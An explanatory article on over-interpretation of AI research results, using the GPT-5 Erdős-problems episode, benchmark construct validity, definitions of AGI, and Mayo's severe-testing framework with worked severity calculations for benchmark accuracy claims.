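# Severe tests and stated limitations as remedies for over-interpreted AI results

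## Over-interpretation in AI research and the remedies proposed for it

Over-interpretation means drawing a stronger or broader conclusion than a result supports. In artificial intelligence (AI) research, it usually starts with a real finding, such as a high test score or a pattern inside a model, and ends with a claim about understanding or general intelligence. Critics have proposed three remedies: tests that a false claim would probably fail, explicit statements of what a study cannot show, and shared standards with outside checking.

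The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that lists 1,103 problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, with references to published solutions, according to Sherwood News' *OpenAI claimed a math breakthrough this weekend only to be smacked down*. In October 2025, the mathematician Mark Sellke posted that OpenAI's model GPT-5 had dealt with ten problems "listed as open" on the site. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice-president for science, then wrote that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*. The Decoder explained that "open" on the site means only that Bloom himself knows of no solution. GPT-5 had found papers in which other people had already solved the problems. The researchers admitted the mistake, and most of the posts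 disappeared.

Weil went beyond the data by treating problems "listed as open" as "previously unsolved". A model that returns a correct solution to a listed problem may have worked it out or found someone else's. Weil's wording excluded the second possibility, which is a rival explanation, an account on which the same result would appear even if the claim were false.

### Language models, benchmarks, AGI and the null hypothesis

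GPT-5 is a large language model (LLM), a program that learns from an enormous body of text to predict what comes next. Its developers then train it further to answer questions and carry out tasks. Because the training text includes so much of what people have published, and many models can also search the web, it is often hard to tell from an answer alone how the model arrived at it.

Researchers compare models mostly with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. The score measures performance on those tasks, and conclusions about other tasks, or about a quality such as reasoning, need a further argument.

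The boldest of these conclusions concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), a contested term that loosely means an AI system with the breadth of human ability, as opposed to a "narrow" system trained for one kind of task. Altmeyer, Demetriou and colleagues (2024) observe in *Position: Stop Making Unscientific AGI Performance Claims* that in practice people argue for progress towards AGI either by showing that a model copes with varied or unseen tasks with little human help, or by showing that its performance surprises people. Surprise is a poor measure of progress because it depends as much on what the observer expected as on what the system did.

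One of the examples Altmeyer and colleagues give is AlphaGeometry, a system for olympiad geometry problems that Google DeepMind presented as a milestone towards AGI. They reply that logical inference programs have proved theorems of Euclidean geometry since the 1950s, without any language model. This is a fair objection to the word "milestone", but their source for it is a LinkedIn post, and they do not show that the older programs could solve the problems AlphaGeometry solved.

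In statistics, the null hypothesis is the claim that stands unless the data provide strong evidence against it. In a drug trial, it is usually that the drug has no effect. For claims about AGI, Altmeyer and colleagues propose the null hypothesis that a model's outputs merely result from an algorithm integrating qualities of its training data. AGI is then the alternative hypothesis, and whoever asserts it has to produce the evidence. In the Erdős case, a sensible null hypothesis would have been that GPT-5 had retrieved known solutions. Reading the references it had found would have settled the matter before anyone posted.

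### Seeing patterns that are not there

Altmeyer and colleagues argue that trained researchers skip such checks because of a "perfect storm" of human psychology and professional incentives. They support the technical half of their argument with their own experiments, which recover meaningful patterns even from an untrained network. They base the psychological half on other people's studies, some of which are much more relevant to AI research than others.

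People find it hard to tell random sequences from non-random ones, and they tend to forget that correlations also arise by chance. Zgraggen, Zhao and colleagues (2018) measured how often this leads people to false conclusions in *Investigating the Effect of the Multiple Comparisons Problem in Visual Analysis*. They generated tables of data about sleep and shopping habits and planted a set number of real correlations in each, so they knew which observations were true. A table with ten attributes had five real correlations among its 45 possible pairs. University students explored the tables with a charting tool and wrote down the observations they thought were reliable. Over 60% of these observations were false.

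*Human-in-the-loop Data Analytics* (Garg and Wang, 2022), a set of lecture slides on the study, gives figures that help to explain the result. The average student recorded between five and six observations, but also made about 22 comparisons that they found uninteresting and did not record. If each of these 28 or so looks at the data independently had a 5% chance of producing a fluke, the chance of at least one fluke would be 1 − 0.95²⁸, or about 76%. A reader who sees only the recorded observations cannot tell how many looks it took to get them. Readers have the same problem when a researcher goes through dozens of layers, prompts or tasks and writes up the striking one.

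The study also provides some evidence that statistical tests help. Nearly 75% of the effects the students claimed to see were not real. That share fell to 11% among claims that passed a statistical test on the same data, and to 4.6% among claims that passed a test on fresh data.

The 60% figure should not be generalized too far, though. Sarma et al. (2024) compare it with a figure of roughly 20% from another study, in which participants had specific tasks instead of exploring freely. The rate must also depend on how much of the data is noise, and most of the data in the 60% study was. Altmeyer and colleagues cite that study as evidence that even people with statistical training see illusory patterns. According to the slides, it found no significant correlation between a background in statistics and accuracy, but its participants were mostly novices, which leaves open whether professional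 researchers do better.

### Seeing a mind

Anthropomorphism is the attribution of human characteristics to things that are not human. In the classic demonstration, from 1944, psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel of Smith College showed students a short film in which two triangles and a disc move around a rectangle. According to Scientific American's *Animating Anthropomorphism*, they told the students only to "write down what happened". One student gave an almost purely geometrical account. All the others described the movements as the actions of living beings, in most cases people, and interpreted a collision as a fight. Altmeyer and colleagues say that the participants read a story into random movements, but Heider and Simmel had choreographed the film. The experiment shows that people readily attribute minds to simple shapes when their movement looks purposeful, and a chatbot's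 text gives people much more to interpret than a moving triangle does.

Altmeyer and colleagues use the three-factor theory that Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo published in 2007 to explain when people anthropomorphize. The first factor is cognitive. People know a lot about being human, and that knowledge comes to mind easily, so they use it to make sense of things they understand less well. The effect is stronger when a thing has features, such as a voice, that bring this knowledge to mind. The second factor is the wish for social connection, which is stronger in lonely people. The third is effectance motivation, the need to deal competently with one's surroundings, which requires explaining and predicting how the things in them behave.

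Experimental evidence supports the third factor. *The Consequences of Anthropomorphic and Teleological Beliefs in a Global Pandemic* reports that Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues gave participants descriptions of gadgets that worked either predictably or unpredictably, and that participants anthropomorphised the unpredictable ones significantly more. Large language models are among the most opaque gadgets. Altmeyer and colleagues add that AI experts are under heavy pressure to demonstrate competence, in universities as well as companies, and infer that they too are prone to anthropomorphise. This follows from the theory, but Altmeyer and colleagues cite no experiment on AI researchers.

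The field's vocabulary contributes to over-interpretation because words such as "learning" and "intelligence" have technical meanings for specialists and much broader ones for everyone else. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) argue in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a review of the recent literature, that understanding AI systems better requires concepts grounded in how the systems are organised and what they have demonstrably done.

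### Confirmation bias and incentives

Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes, and to interpret evidence in its favour. It need not involve any personal stake. The form that matters most here is neglect of the alternative. Write H for the claim and E for the result. By Bayes' rule, the result changes the odds on the claim by the ratio

P(E | H) / P(E | not H).

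A researcher with this bias checks that the numerator is high, meaning that the result is likely if the model really understands. But if the result is just as likely when the model understands nothing, the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. Altmeyer and colleagues think AI research is especially prone to this bias because its hypotheses are often implicit. A typical paper reports that one system is more accurate than another, which is reasonable for an engineering result. The problem arises when the same paper also makes a claim about intelligence without saying what results to expect if that claim were false.

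They also point to a general bias in AI's favour. Kloft and colleagues, in *AI enhances our performance* (2023), told participants that an AI system would assist them in a task, but the system was fake. Participants still performed better and responded faster, even when the researchers had told them to expect the system to perform poorly. This placebo effect concerns users, so it is only weak evidence about how scientists read results. It does suggest that a verbal warning may do little to lower people's expectations, which is a problem for any remedy that consists of warnings.

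Incentives also encourage over-interpretation. Altmeyer and colleagues describe a field with too many submissions to read, venues that reward novelty and performance, and companies with AGI as an explicit business goal. An inflated claim helps a paper stand out and makes a good sales pitch. People can make such claims without being dishonest, and Altmeyer and colleagues worry that those who gain from a claim will also sincerely believe it.

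### The three recommendations

Altmeyer and colleagues draw three recommendations from this diagnosis.

1. **Acknowledgement of human bias.** Researchers should be mindful of the risks of human bias and anthropomorphism when they interpret results, and explicit about them. They can do this in the discussion of the results and also in a dedicated limitations section.
2. **Stronger testing.** Researchers should refrain from conclusions about AGI unless they can base them on strong hypothesis tests.
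3. **Epistemologically robust standards.** The field needs more precise definitions of terms like "intelligence" and "AGI". It should work out how to measure them collaboratively and with public accountability, leaving explicit room for independent review and external audit by the broader community.

They would also like the field to organise red-teaming, in which colleagues try to break a claim. They want people to be credited for specific contributions, as in open-source software projects, so that finding an error earns recognition too.

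The three recommendations are sensible but far from complete. The first relies on authors noticing biases that the paper itself describes as largely unconscious, and the second does not specify when a test counts as strong. The paper also offers no evidence that any of the three reduces over-interpretation. The closest evidence in the studies above is the drop in false discoveries when Zgraggen and colleagues tested the students' claims on fresh data, which supports the second recommendation.

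The advice is also decades old. In 1976 Drew McDermott criticised AI researchers for using suggestive names and for mixing speculation with technical claims. In 1988, when the field rarely published evaluations, Paul Cohen and Adele Howe urged authors to ask why a system works and when it won't. Lipton and Steinhardt's *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018) recounts this history and adds four complaints: speculation presented as explanation, failure to identify what caused an improvement, mathematics that impresses more than it clarifies, and misuse of language.

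Two of their examples are over-interpretation in the sense used here, though neither concerns AGI. Researchers had credited a series of gains in language modelling to new network designs. Melis and colleagues then showed that the gains came from better tuning of the settings, and that a barely modified design from 1997 performed best when tuned as carefully. In a "reading comprehension" benchmark, a single sentence was enough to answer 73% of the questions, and only 2% required more than one. The rest were ambiguous or faulty. Anyone who took the benchmark's name literally would have thought the models were doing something much harder than they were.

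Lipton and Steinhardt take seriously the objection that strict standards slow a field down. The 2012 paper that set off the boom in deep learning combined several techniques without testing which of them mattered, and some later proved unnecessary. Waiting for those tests might not have been worth the delay. They answer that the standards often require only a few extra days of experiments and more careful writing, and that authors should set them aside where they would keep a good idea from being published.

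Caution can also lead a reader to dismiss a real ability, as happened in the Erdős affair. Olson (2025), in *OpenAI’s ‘Breakthrough’ Is a Sobering Reality Check*, wrote that the model had "simply scraped answers off the internet and regurgitated them as its own". By Bloom's account, GPT-5 had found references that he, the keeper of the list, had missed. Finding such references is a useful skill in a research assistant, though it is not the ability Weil announced.

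Avoiding both errors takes several steps, and their order matters. A researcher first has to word the claim so that it could turn out false, and then find a test that it would probably fail if it were. Somebody also has to decide which side carries the burden of proof. The test differs for a claim about what a model represents internally and a claim about a benchmark score, but in either case the researcher should settle on the analysis before seeing the results. The authors can state the result's limitations, and outsiders can check the result, only after these steps.

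## Stating a claim about general intelligence so that it can fail

Weil's claim about the Erdős problems was false, but anyone could check it against the published papers. If he had written that GPT-5 showed signs of general intelligence, no published paper could have shown whether he was right, because researchers do not agree on what such a sign would be. A claim becomes testable when its author says which observation would count against it. Claims about general intelligence usually have to be split into smaller ones first.

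### Four claims from one score

Suppose a model answers 280 of 400 reasoning questions correctly. A researcher could report any of four things:

1. The model scored 70% on these 400 items.
2. It would score about 70% on fresh items of the same kind.
3. It has the ability that the test's designers wanted to measure, in this case reasoning.
4. It is generally intelligent.

Every step down the list adds an assumption, and a different observation would refute it.

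The score itself assumes only that someone marked the answers correctly, so re-marking the stored answers could refute it. But marking is not trivial. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, compared their rankings of three models with those of HELM, an earlier benchmark study. The average rank correlation was 0.74 on ten benchmarks but only 0.25 on four others, where the models answered freely and a program looked for an exact match with the answer key. The two studies had prompted the models differently, which probably changed the format of the answers. Three models are too few for a precise estimate, but the result is a good reason to report the prompt and the marking rule with the score.

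The prediction about fresh items assumes that the 400 items are a fair sample of some larger class and that the model did not see them in training. If the items are independent, the standard error of the score is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 400), or 2.3 percentage points, and two scores from 400 items each will differ by more than about 6.4 points by chance only once in 20 times. A score of 60% on 400 fresh items would therefore refute the prediction.

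The researcher also has to say what "the same kind" covers. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of AIME, a mathematics exam taken without calculators. Its examiners choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a good score would not predict how well a model handles larger numbers.

Saying that the model can reason assumes that reasoning produced the correct answers, and that the questions cover enough of what people mean by reasoning. This claim would be doubtful if changing the names in the questions sharply lowered the score, or if a program that only matched keywords also scored 70%.

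Claiming that a model has general intelligence also means assuming that a model that reasons well is good at things the test didn't cover. This is reasonable to assume about people, since those who do well on one cognitive test tend to do well on others, but it needs separate evidence for models. Failing a task that most adults can do would count against the claim, but only if the researcher had said beforehand that general intelligence includes that task. Otherwise the researcher could reply that the task doesn't matter.

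### Construct validity

Psychologists have studied the step from a score to an ability more than the other steps. In their terms, a construct is the quality that a test's designers want to measure, and construct validity is the degree to which the score measures that quality and not something else. The idea comes from testing traits such as personality, which nobody can observe directly.

Because researchers can't observe the construct directly and compare the score with it, they check validity indirectly. They ask whether the items cover all the important parts of the construct (content validity) and whether the score predicts later performance (predictive validity). They also check whether a reasoning test ranks models in a similar order to other reasoning tests (convergent validity) and agrees less with tests of other things (discriminant validity). A reasoning test that agrees as closely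 with vocabulary tests as with other reasoning tests may be measuring vocabulary.

Bean and colleagues examined how language-model benchmarks define, sample and score what they measure. They searched the titles and abstracts of 46,114 articles from six leading conferences for mentions of benchmarks and language models, which left 2,189. A small language model narrowed these to 522. Then 29 expert reviewers selected 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark, and recorded these details for each one.

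Most of the articles (78.2%) defined what they were meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions concerned something contested, such as harmlessness. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. Just 53.4% presented any evidence of construct validity, meaning evidence that a score reflects the ability it is supposed to measure, even though the reviewers counted articles that merely suggested their design captured users' intentions better.

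The percentages are imprecise, though the main finding doesn't depend on a few percentage points. Two reviewers independently coded a sample of 46 articles, and their agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review.

Bean and colleagues apply their advice to GSM8K, a widely used set of school mathematics problems. They judge it generally valid as a measure of performance on such problems. But its designers also describe it as useful for probing "informal reasoning ability", and attribute its difficulty to both reading comprehension and logical reasoning. Bean and colleagues would measure these two separately, because a model gets the same mark whether it misreads a question or draws the wrong conclusion from it. They also recommend analysing the errors. If most of a model's mistakes are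 in formatting, a low score is weak evidence about its reasoning.

Desai and colleagues ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, dropped eight benchmarks with unreliable or barely differing results, and correlated the models' rankings on the rest. Reasoning benchmarks agreed with knowledge benchmarks about as well as with each other. Sharing an answer format and scoring method predicted agreement between benchmarks better than sharing a concept did (regression coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138).

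One of their cases is BBQ, a test of social bias whose label can mislead. It has questions like this one: Maria and John often go to the gym together, so who is strong? The correct answer is that the text doesn't give enough information to tell. A prejudiced model may answer "John", but so may a model that reasons badly. Accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). Companies often report BBQ accuracy as the only bias result for a new model, so a model that looks less biased may just reason better.

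Benchmarks can pass these checks too. Some test whether a model refuses harmful requests, and others test whether it also refuses harmless ones. Desai and colleagues found that models that did better on the first kind tended to do worse on the second, as one would expect if the two kinds measure different things.

### One ability or many

Reasoning and knowledge benchmarks may agree so closely because they don't distinguish well between the two. A single general ability could also raise a model's scores on everything, which would strengthen the case for general intelligence. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis doesn't account for such a dominant dimension.

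The second author of the benchmark review looked for it in his master's thesis. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, used the results of 4,395 models on 19 kinds of multiple-choice problem, from detecting sarcasm to tracking shuffled objects. The average rank correlation between the kinds of problem was 0.64. He then applied factor analysis, a method that explains many scores by a few hidden variables:

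B = LF + E.

B holds the scores, F holds each model's level on the hidden factors, L holds the weight of each factor in each kind of problem, and E is error. One factor accounted for 72% of the variance the scores shared. Other researchers had found a similar factor and named it "Artificial General Ability". Kearns argues that it is largely a stand-in for model size, because it correlates with the number of parameters, the adjustable values that a model learns in training (R² = 0.474). His own statistical model includes size as an influence on the factors and fits the scores with an S-shaped curve instead of a straight line. In that model, three factors replaced the dominant one, explaining 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance.

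His results don't fully support this argument. He also fitted a version with the S-shaped curve but without size, and it produced almost the same three factors (41%, 37% and 14%). The curve alone was therefore enough to break up the dominant factor. When he removed the effect of size from the scores, the average correlation fell only from 0.64 to 0.48. If large models are more able at all kinds of tasks, a correlation with size is no objection to a general ability. The thesis does establish that a strong common factor is poor evidence of general intelligence by itself, because whether one appears can depend on the choice of curve.

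The thesis also contains a small over-interpretation. Its abstract credits the new model with "higher predictive accuracy" on benchmarks the model had not seen. The model's average squared error was lower than that of the main rival method, 1.156 against 1.473. But Kearns reports in the results that the difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.637), and about 70% of it comes from one of the 19 kinds of problem.

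### Definitions of AGI as test targets

Testing a claim about AGI first requires a definition that specifies which tasks count. Existing definitions differ greatly in how easily a claim based on them could fail.

Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, discuss several definitions of AGI. OpenAI publicly defines it as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. To test that, someone would have to list the work, value it and decide what "most" means. According to press reports, OpenAI and Microsoft also agreed on a private definition, under which OpenAI reaches AGI when it has systems that can generate at least $100 billion in profits. A claim to have met this criterion has the advantage that it can fail, and it is much easier to test because the test is mostly accounting. But the criterion has hardly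 any construct validity, since a company could earn that sum with a narrow product, and a generally intelligent system that its makers gave away would earn nothing.

François Chollet, the creator of the ARC reasoning benchmarks, proposes that AGI will exist when nobody can create a benchmark that is easy for humans but impossible for AI. A single benchmark of this kind refutes the claim that AGI has arrived. Confirming the claim is harder, because people may fail to create such a benchmark only because they lack imagination.

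*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) observes that AI researchers have mostly debated general intelligence without consulting the psychologists who study it in humans. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Hendrycks and colleagues, is an exception. It defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency". Its list of abilities comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists derived from a century of test results. The theory puts general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as fluid reasoning below it, and more than 80 narrow abilities at the bottom.

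*A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) matches the ten domains of the AGI test to these broad abilities. The theory also includes smell, touch and movement, which a test for purely digital systems leaves out.

Each domain contributes up to ten points to a total of 100%. GPT-4 scored 27%. GPT-5 scored 57%, with full marks in two domains and zero for storing long-term memories. Under this definition, the claim that GPT-5 was an AGI in 2025 is false, and a critic can point to the domain where it failed. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a framework for judging claims about AGI, credits the definition with naming a precise comparison group. It adds that people still choose how to adapt the tests, weight them and set the pass mark, and that they should disclose those choices.

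A benchmark's mix of questions can greatly affect what its average score measures. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* that MMLU, a popular knowledge benchmark, has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. A simple average therefore counts law almost six times as heavily as chemistry, though nobody has argued that law is a better sign of general intelligence.

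A more basic problem with the definition of Hendrycks and colleagues is that it doesn't make clear whether all AGIs would score 100% or only some would. A lower score, such as GPT-5's 57%, proves that a system is not an AGI only if all AGIs would score 100%.

The stronger reading makes the definition useful as a test, but it is hard to believe. The memory test excludes external tools such as search, so a future system that kept its memories in an outside database might do everything an educated adult can do and still fail. Hendrycks and colleagues could reply that such tools only hide a weakness, but they tested GPT-5 in a mode that lets it write out intermediate steps before some of its answers, and it isn't obvious why this aid counts as part of the system if a database doesn't. A researcher who uses the definition should first state which parts of the system are under test and whether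 a score below 100% rules out AGI.

### Competence and performance

A low score doesn't always mean that an ability is missing. Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, the underlying capacity, from performance, how that capacity shows on a particular occasion. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with a test of whether a child understands mistaken beliefs. While a boy called Maxi is away, someone moves his chocolate from one cupboard to another, and the child has to predict where he will look for it. A child may fail because she misunderstands the question. Likewise, a language model that hasn't yet been trained to answer questions may not reply in the required format, yet still give the correct answer a higher probability than the wrong one.

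The distinction is fair, but it can also make a claim impossible to refute. People who believe that a model can reason can blame every failure on the prompt, and sceptics can attribute every success to memorised answers. To avoid this, both sides can agree beforehand on what counts as a fair test. For the 400 items, a researcher might predict a score of at least 65% under each of five wordings of the instructions. If the model falls short and its defenders blame the answer format, they can change the format and test it again. If the score stays low, they can no longer blame the format.

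Definitions of AGI need the same care. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* criticizes the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues for not specifying whether performing well when prompted is enough. A model could answer every question and still never start a task by itself, and more test questions would not resolve a disagreement about whether such a model is AGI.

### The dispute over human tests

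Developers often report their models' scores on admission tests, such as the SAT for American colleges or the LSAT for law schools, alongside those of human candidates. Sühr and colleagues consider it a mistake to treat the models' scores as strong evidence of human-like traits. They compare this to strapping a heart rate monitor to a robot arm, where the monitor may display a number even though the robot has no pulse.

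Their argument starts from how psychologists construct a test. Psychologists write items for a particular population, such as English-speaking adults, and use a sample's answers to check that the items reflect the trait they want to measure. A model doesn't belong to that population. The trait may not apply to a model either, since the theory behind it describes creatures with bodies and social lives.

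A model can score like a typical person on a personality test even if its answers don't depend on the questions. Sühr and colleagues note that on a five-point scale, human averages lie close to the middle, between 2.89 and 3.66 in one large sample. Many tests also reverse some of their items, so that agreement lowers the score. Suppose half the items are reversed and a model answers 4 to everything. It scores 4 on one half and 2 on the other, for an average of 3, which is within the human range.

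For a better test, Sühr and colleagues turn to measurement invariance, the condition that a test works in the same way for different groups. They write the answer to item i as

Xᵢ = αᵢ + λᵢξ + εᵢ,

where ξ is the trait, αᵢ a baseline, λᵢ the strength with which the trait affects the answer, and εᵢ noise. Under measurement invariance, people and models with the same level of the trait would have the same distribution of answers. Researchers can estimate the values of α and λ separately for people and for models, and then compare them. If they differ, either the test is flawed or the trait works differently in the two groups. Earlier work by Sühr and others found that the answers of language models to personality tests do not vary in the pattern that human answers do. Kearns makes a similar objection to carrying the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory over to language models, since humans don't become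 more able with added parameters.

There are good replies to this. A failure of invariance doesn't prove that the model lacks the ability, because the model may reach the same result in another way. The philosophers Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf call it anthropocentric bias to dismiss an ability because the model doesn't achieve it as humans do. Comparisons with humans can also be unfair to the model. Van Duijn and colleagues mention studies in which human participants got instructions and practice trials while the models got none. Sühr and colleagues themselves accept that comparisons with humans can offer valuable insights.

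Much of the disagreement disappears once the claim is stated precisely. An exam is a good test of whether a model would pass it, and this claim requires no theory of how the model produces its answers. To claim that the model reasons as well as a person with the same score, we need measurement invariance or other evidence that the score means the same thing for both. Hendrycks and colleagues need this stronger kind of claim because they use test scores to draw conclusions about cognitive abilities.

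### Whether to drop the term

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want researchers to stop treating AGI as the field's guiding goal. They argue that a vague goal leads to vague experiments, whose results people can later interpret as support for almost anything. They add that people who use the same word overlook how much they disagree. They recommend that researchers pursue many specific goals instead and involve more disciplines and affected communities in choosing them.

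They consider the reply that better definitions would solve the problem, and admit they cannot rule this out. They mention a proposal by Morris and colleagues that grades systems into levels and separates how well a system performs from how many tasks it covers. Their main answer is that even the most careful definition will not rid the word of its cultural associations, which let interested parties project hopes and fears onto it.

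This is a strong argument against pursuing AGI as a goal, but a weaker one against testing claims that a system is AGI. Researchers also disagree about what privacy and fairness mean, as Blili-Hamelin and colleagues point out, and both remain useful subjects of research. Companies will keep making claims about AGI whether or not researchers like the term, and refuting such a claim requires a definition. Despite its faults, the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues has already served to refute such a claim about GPT-5.

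The associations of the term "AGI" call for care in reporting the result. "GPT-5 scored 57% on this set of tests, and zero for storing long-term memories" is a claim that others can check and refute. "GPT-5 is 57% of the way to AGI" also assumes that progress toward AGI follows a single scale on which every point is an equal step, which a sum of ten scores cannot show.

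## What makes a test severe

In their conclusion, Altmeyer and colleagues call for "severe tests" of claims about human-like intelligence, but they don't define the term. The idea comes from the philosopher Karl Popper, and Deborah Mayo, a philosopher at Virginia Tech, has turned it into a probability that researchers can sometimes calculate. Roughly, a claim has passed a severe test if it would probably have failed had it been false. The probability is easy to calculate for a claim about a model's accuracy, but for a claim about reasoning or general intelligence, researchers can often calculate only an upper limit, which can still show that a test is weak.

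### From Popper to Mayo

Popper distrusted theories that could explain anything. In her blog post *Insevere Tests of Severe Testing* (2022), Mayo retells one of his examples, the "inferiority complex" in Alfred Adler's psychology. An Adlerian could attribute any behaviour to the complex, so no behaviour could count against the theory. Popper thought a theory deserved credit only for surviving tests it might well have failed. Other philosophers measured evidence by how much it raised the probability of a hypothesis. Popper objected that this probability doesn't show how hard anyone has tried to refute it.

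He never settled on a definition of severity, and he denied that anyone could fully formalise it. Mayo has worked on the problem since the early 1990s, using the error probabilities of modern statistics. On her account, data support a claim only if they meet two conditions:

1. The data agree with the claim.
2. If the claim were false, it would probably not have passed the test so well.

A claim can easily agree with the evidence without having been severely tested, as Adler's theory shows. The correct solutions to the Erdős problems agreed with Weil's claim but did not test it severely, because a model that had only found other people's papers would also have returned correct solutions.

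Severity belongs to a particular claim, given a particular test and result, and Mayo insists that it is wrong to call a test severe in itself. The same result can therefore support a modest claim well and an ambitious one badly. Severity also doesn't depend on whether the claim is true. If GPT-5 later solved one of the ten problems unaided, Weil's posts would still have been poor evidence that it could.

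### Calculating the severity of a claim about accuracy

In her encyclopedia entry *Severe Testing* (2025), Mayo gives a formula for claims that some quantity μ exceeds a threshold μ₁:

SEV(μ > μ₁) = P(d(X) ≤ d(x₀); μ = μ₁).

For a benchmark, the symbols mean the following:

- μ is the model's true accuracy, the share of all items of this kind that it would answer correctly.
- μ₁ is the threshold in the claim, such as 65%.
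- X stands for any result the test could have produced, and x₀ for the result it did produce.
- d is the test statistic, which expresses a result as its distance from a reference value in standard errors. Here, a higher score gives a higher d.
- P is a probability, and the part after the semicolon is the assumption under which to calculate it.

The severity of the claim "true accuracy exceeds 65%" is the probability that a model with a true accuracy of exactly 65% would have scored no higher than this one did. The claim would also be false for a model with a true accuracy of 50%, but that model would be even less likely to score so well. A true accuracy of exactly 65% is therefore the hardest case to rule out and gives the lowest severity.

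The invented model from earlier answers 280 of 400 independent items correctly, a score of 70%. If its true accuracy were 65%, the standard error would be √(0.65 × 0.35 / 400), or 2.4 percentage points. The score is 2.1 standard errors above 65%, and about 98% of a normal distribution lies below that point, so the severity is about 0.98. The same calculation gives the other values in this table, which also covers a score of 70% on 1,600 items.

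| Claim about true accuracy | Severity with 400 items | Severity with 1,600 items |
|---|---|---|
| It exceeds 65% | 0.98 | over 0.99 |
| It exceeds 68% | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| It exceeds 70% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| It exceeds 72% | 0.19 | 0.04 |

Mayo considers a severity of 0.80 poor evidence. If the true accuracy were 68%, one test in five would still produce a score of 70% or higher. The claim that accuracy exceeds the observed 70% has a severity of 0.50, because a model with a true accuracy of exactly 70% scores above 70% about half the time. A score of 70% therefore can't show that the true accuracy is any higher. Mayo recommends always reporting at least one claim that the data do not support. Here, a researcher could write that the model's accuracy exceeds 65% but that the test does not show that it exceeds 70%.

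The same standard applies to sceptical claims. Suppose another model scores 66% on the 400 items. This is poor evidence that its true accuracy exceeds 65% (severity 0.66), and even poorer evidence that its true accuracy is 65% or lower (severity 0.34). A critic can safely say that the true accuracy is no higher than 70%, which has a severity of 0.96.

These figures depend on assumptions, and until someone has checked them, Mayo calls the figures only an "indication" of severity. The assumption that the items are independent is easy to violate. Suppose the 400 items consist of 100 texts with four questions each, and the model always gets all four right or all four wrong. The test then has only 100 independent results, and the severity for the claim that accuracy exceeds 65% falls from 0.98 to about 0.85.

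### Changing the claim but not the test

Now suppose the researcher claims from the same 280 correct answers that the model solves problems it has not seen. This claim could be false because of contamination, which means that the training data contained test items or near copies of them. If a model that had memorised such items would have a 0.6 probability of scoring at least 70%, it would have only a 0.4 probability of scoring lower, so the severity of the new claim is at most 0.4.

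It is "at most" 0.4 because memorisation is only one way in which the claim could be false. For any rival explanation R,

SEV(claim) ≤ 1 − P(score of at least 70%; R).

The rival explanation most likely to produce the result limits how severe the test can be. A program that picks answers by matching keywords might have a 0.3 probability of reaching 70%. That rival alone would allow a severity of up to 0.7, but memorisation still limits the severity to 0.4.

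Adding items doesn't solve the problem of memorisation. In the table, quadrupling the number of items raised the severity of "exceeds 68%" from 0.80 to 0.96 because a larger sample makes a lucky score less likely. But if the whole benchmark was on a website that went into the training data, the other 1,200 items probably leaked along with the first 400. As long as a memorising model still has a 0.6 probability of reaching 70%, the limit on severity stays at 0.4. An error bar of one percentage point on the score would not change this limit, and it might make the result look more convincing than it is.

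The researcher could make the test more severe by writing new items on which a memorising model has only a 0.02 probability of reaching 70%. If the tested model still scores 70%, the possibility of memorisation now limits the severity only to 0.98. But the keyword-matching program may do just as well on the new items as on the old ones, and the severity would then be at most 0.7. To raise it further, the researcher would need items on which keywords mislead. An improvement aimed at one rival can leave the severity unchanged if a different rival sets the limit.

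### Comparing a claim with only one alternative

Researchers often argue for a claim by showing that it explains the data much better than some alternative. Mayo (2025) points out in *Severe Testing: Error Statistics versus Bayes Factor Tests* that this can go wrong when the two hypotheses don't cover all the possibilities. She calls this error the fallacy of non-exhaustive contrastivism. Suppose one hypothesis is that 90% of swans are white and the other is that all swans are black. A single white swan refutes the second hypothesis, so the first explains the data infinitely better. Yet that swan is hardly any evidence that the figure is 90% rather than 30% or 60%. Even a sample with 30% white swans would favour the 90% hypothesis over its rival.

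To avoid the fallacy, a researcher has to test the claim against its denial, which here includes every other percentage of white swans. The accuracy example meets this requirement because the denial of "exceeds 65%" is "65% or lower", and the two cover every possible accuracy.

Altmeyer and colleagues propose two hypotheses for AGI that can both be true. The first is that a model's outputs hint at AGI, and the second is that they merely result from an algorithm that integrates its training data. If anyone ever builds an AGI by training a neural network, its outputs will also result from such an algorithm. The word "merely" seems to rule out this overlap, but it does so only by definition and doesn't indicate which results would tell the two hypotheses apart.

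Rejecting the null hypothesis that a model only recombines its training data would not establish the alternative that it is an AGI, because both can be false. For example, a model that looks up an answer with a search tool need not be an AGI, and the answer need not come from its training data. Similarly, if a model solves new geometry problems unlike anything in its training data, there is good reason to doubt that it only recombines what it has read, but it could still be a narrow system that does little besides geometry.

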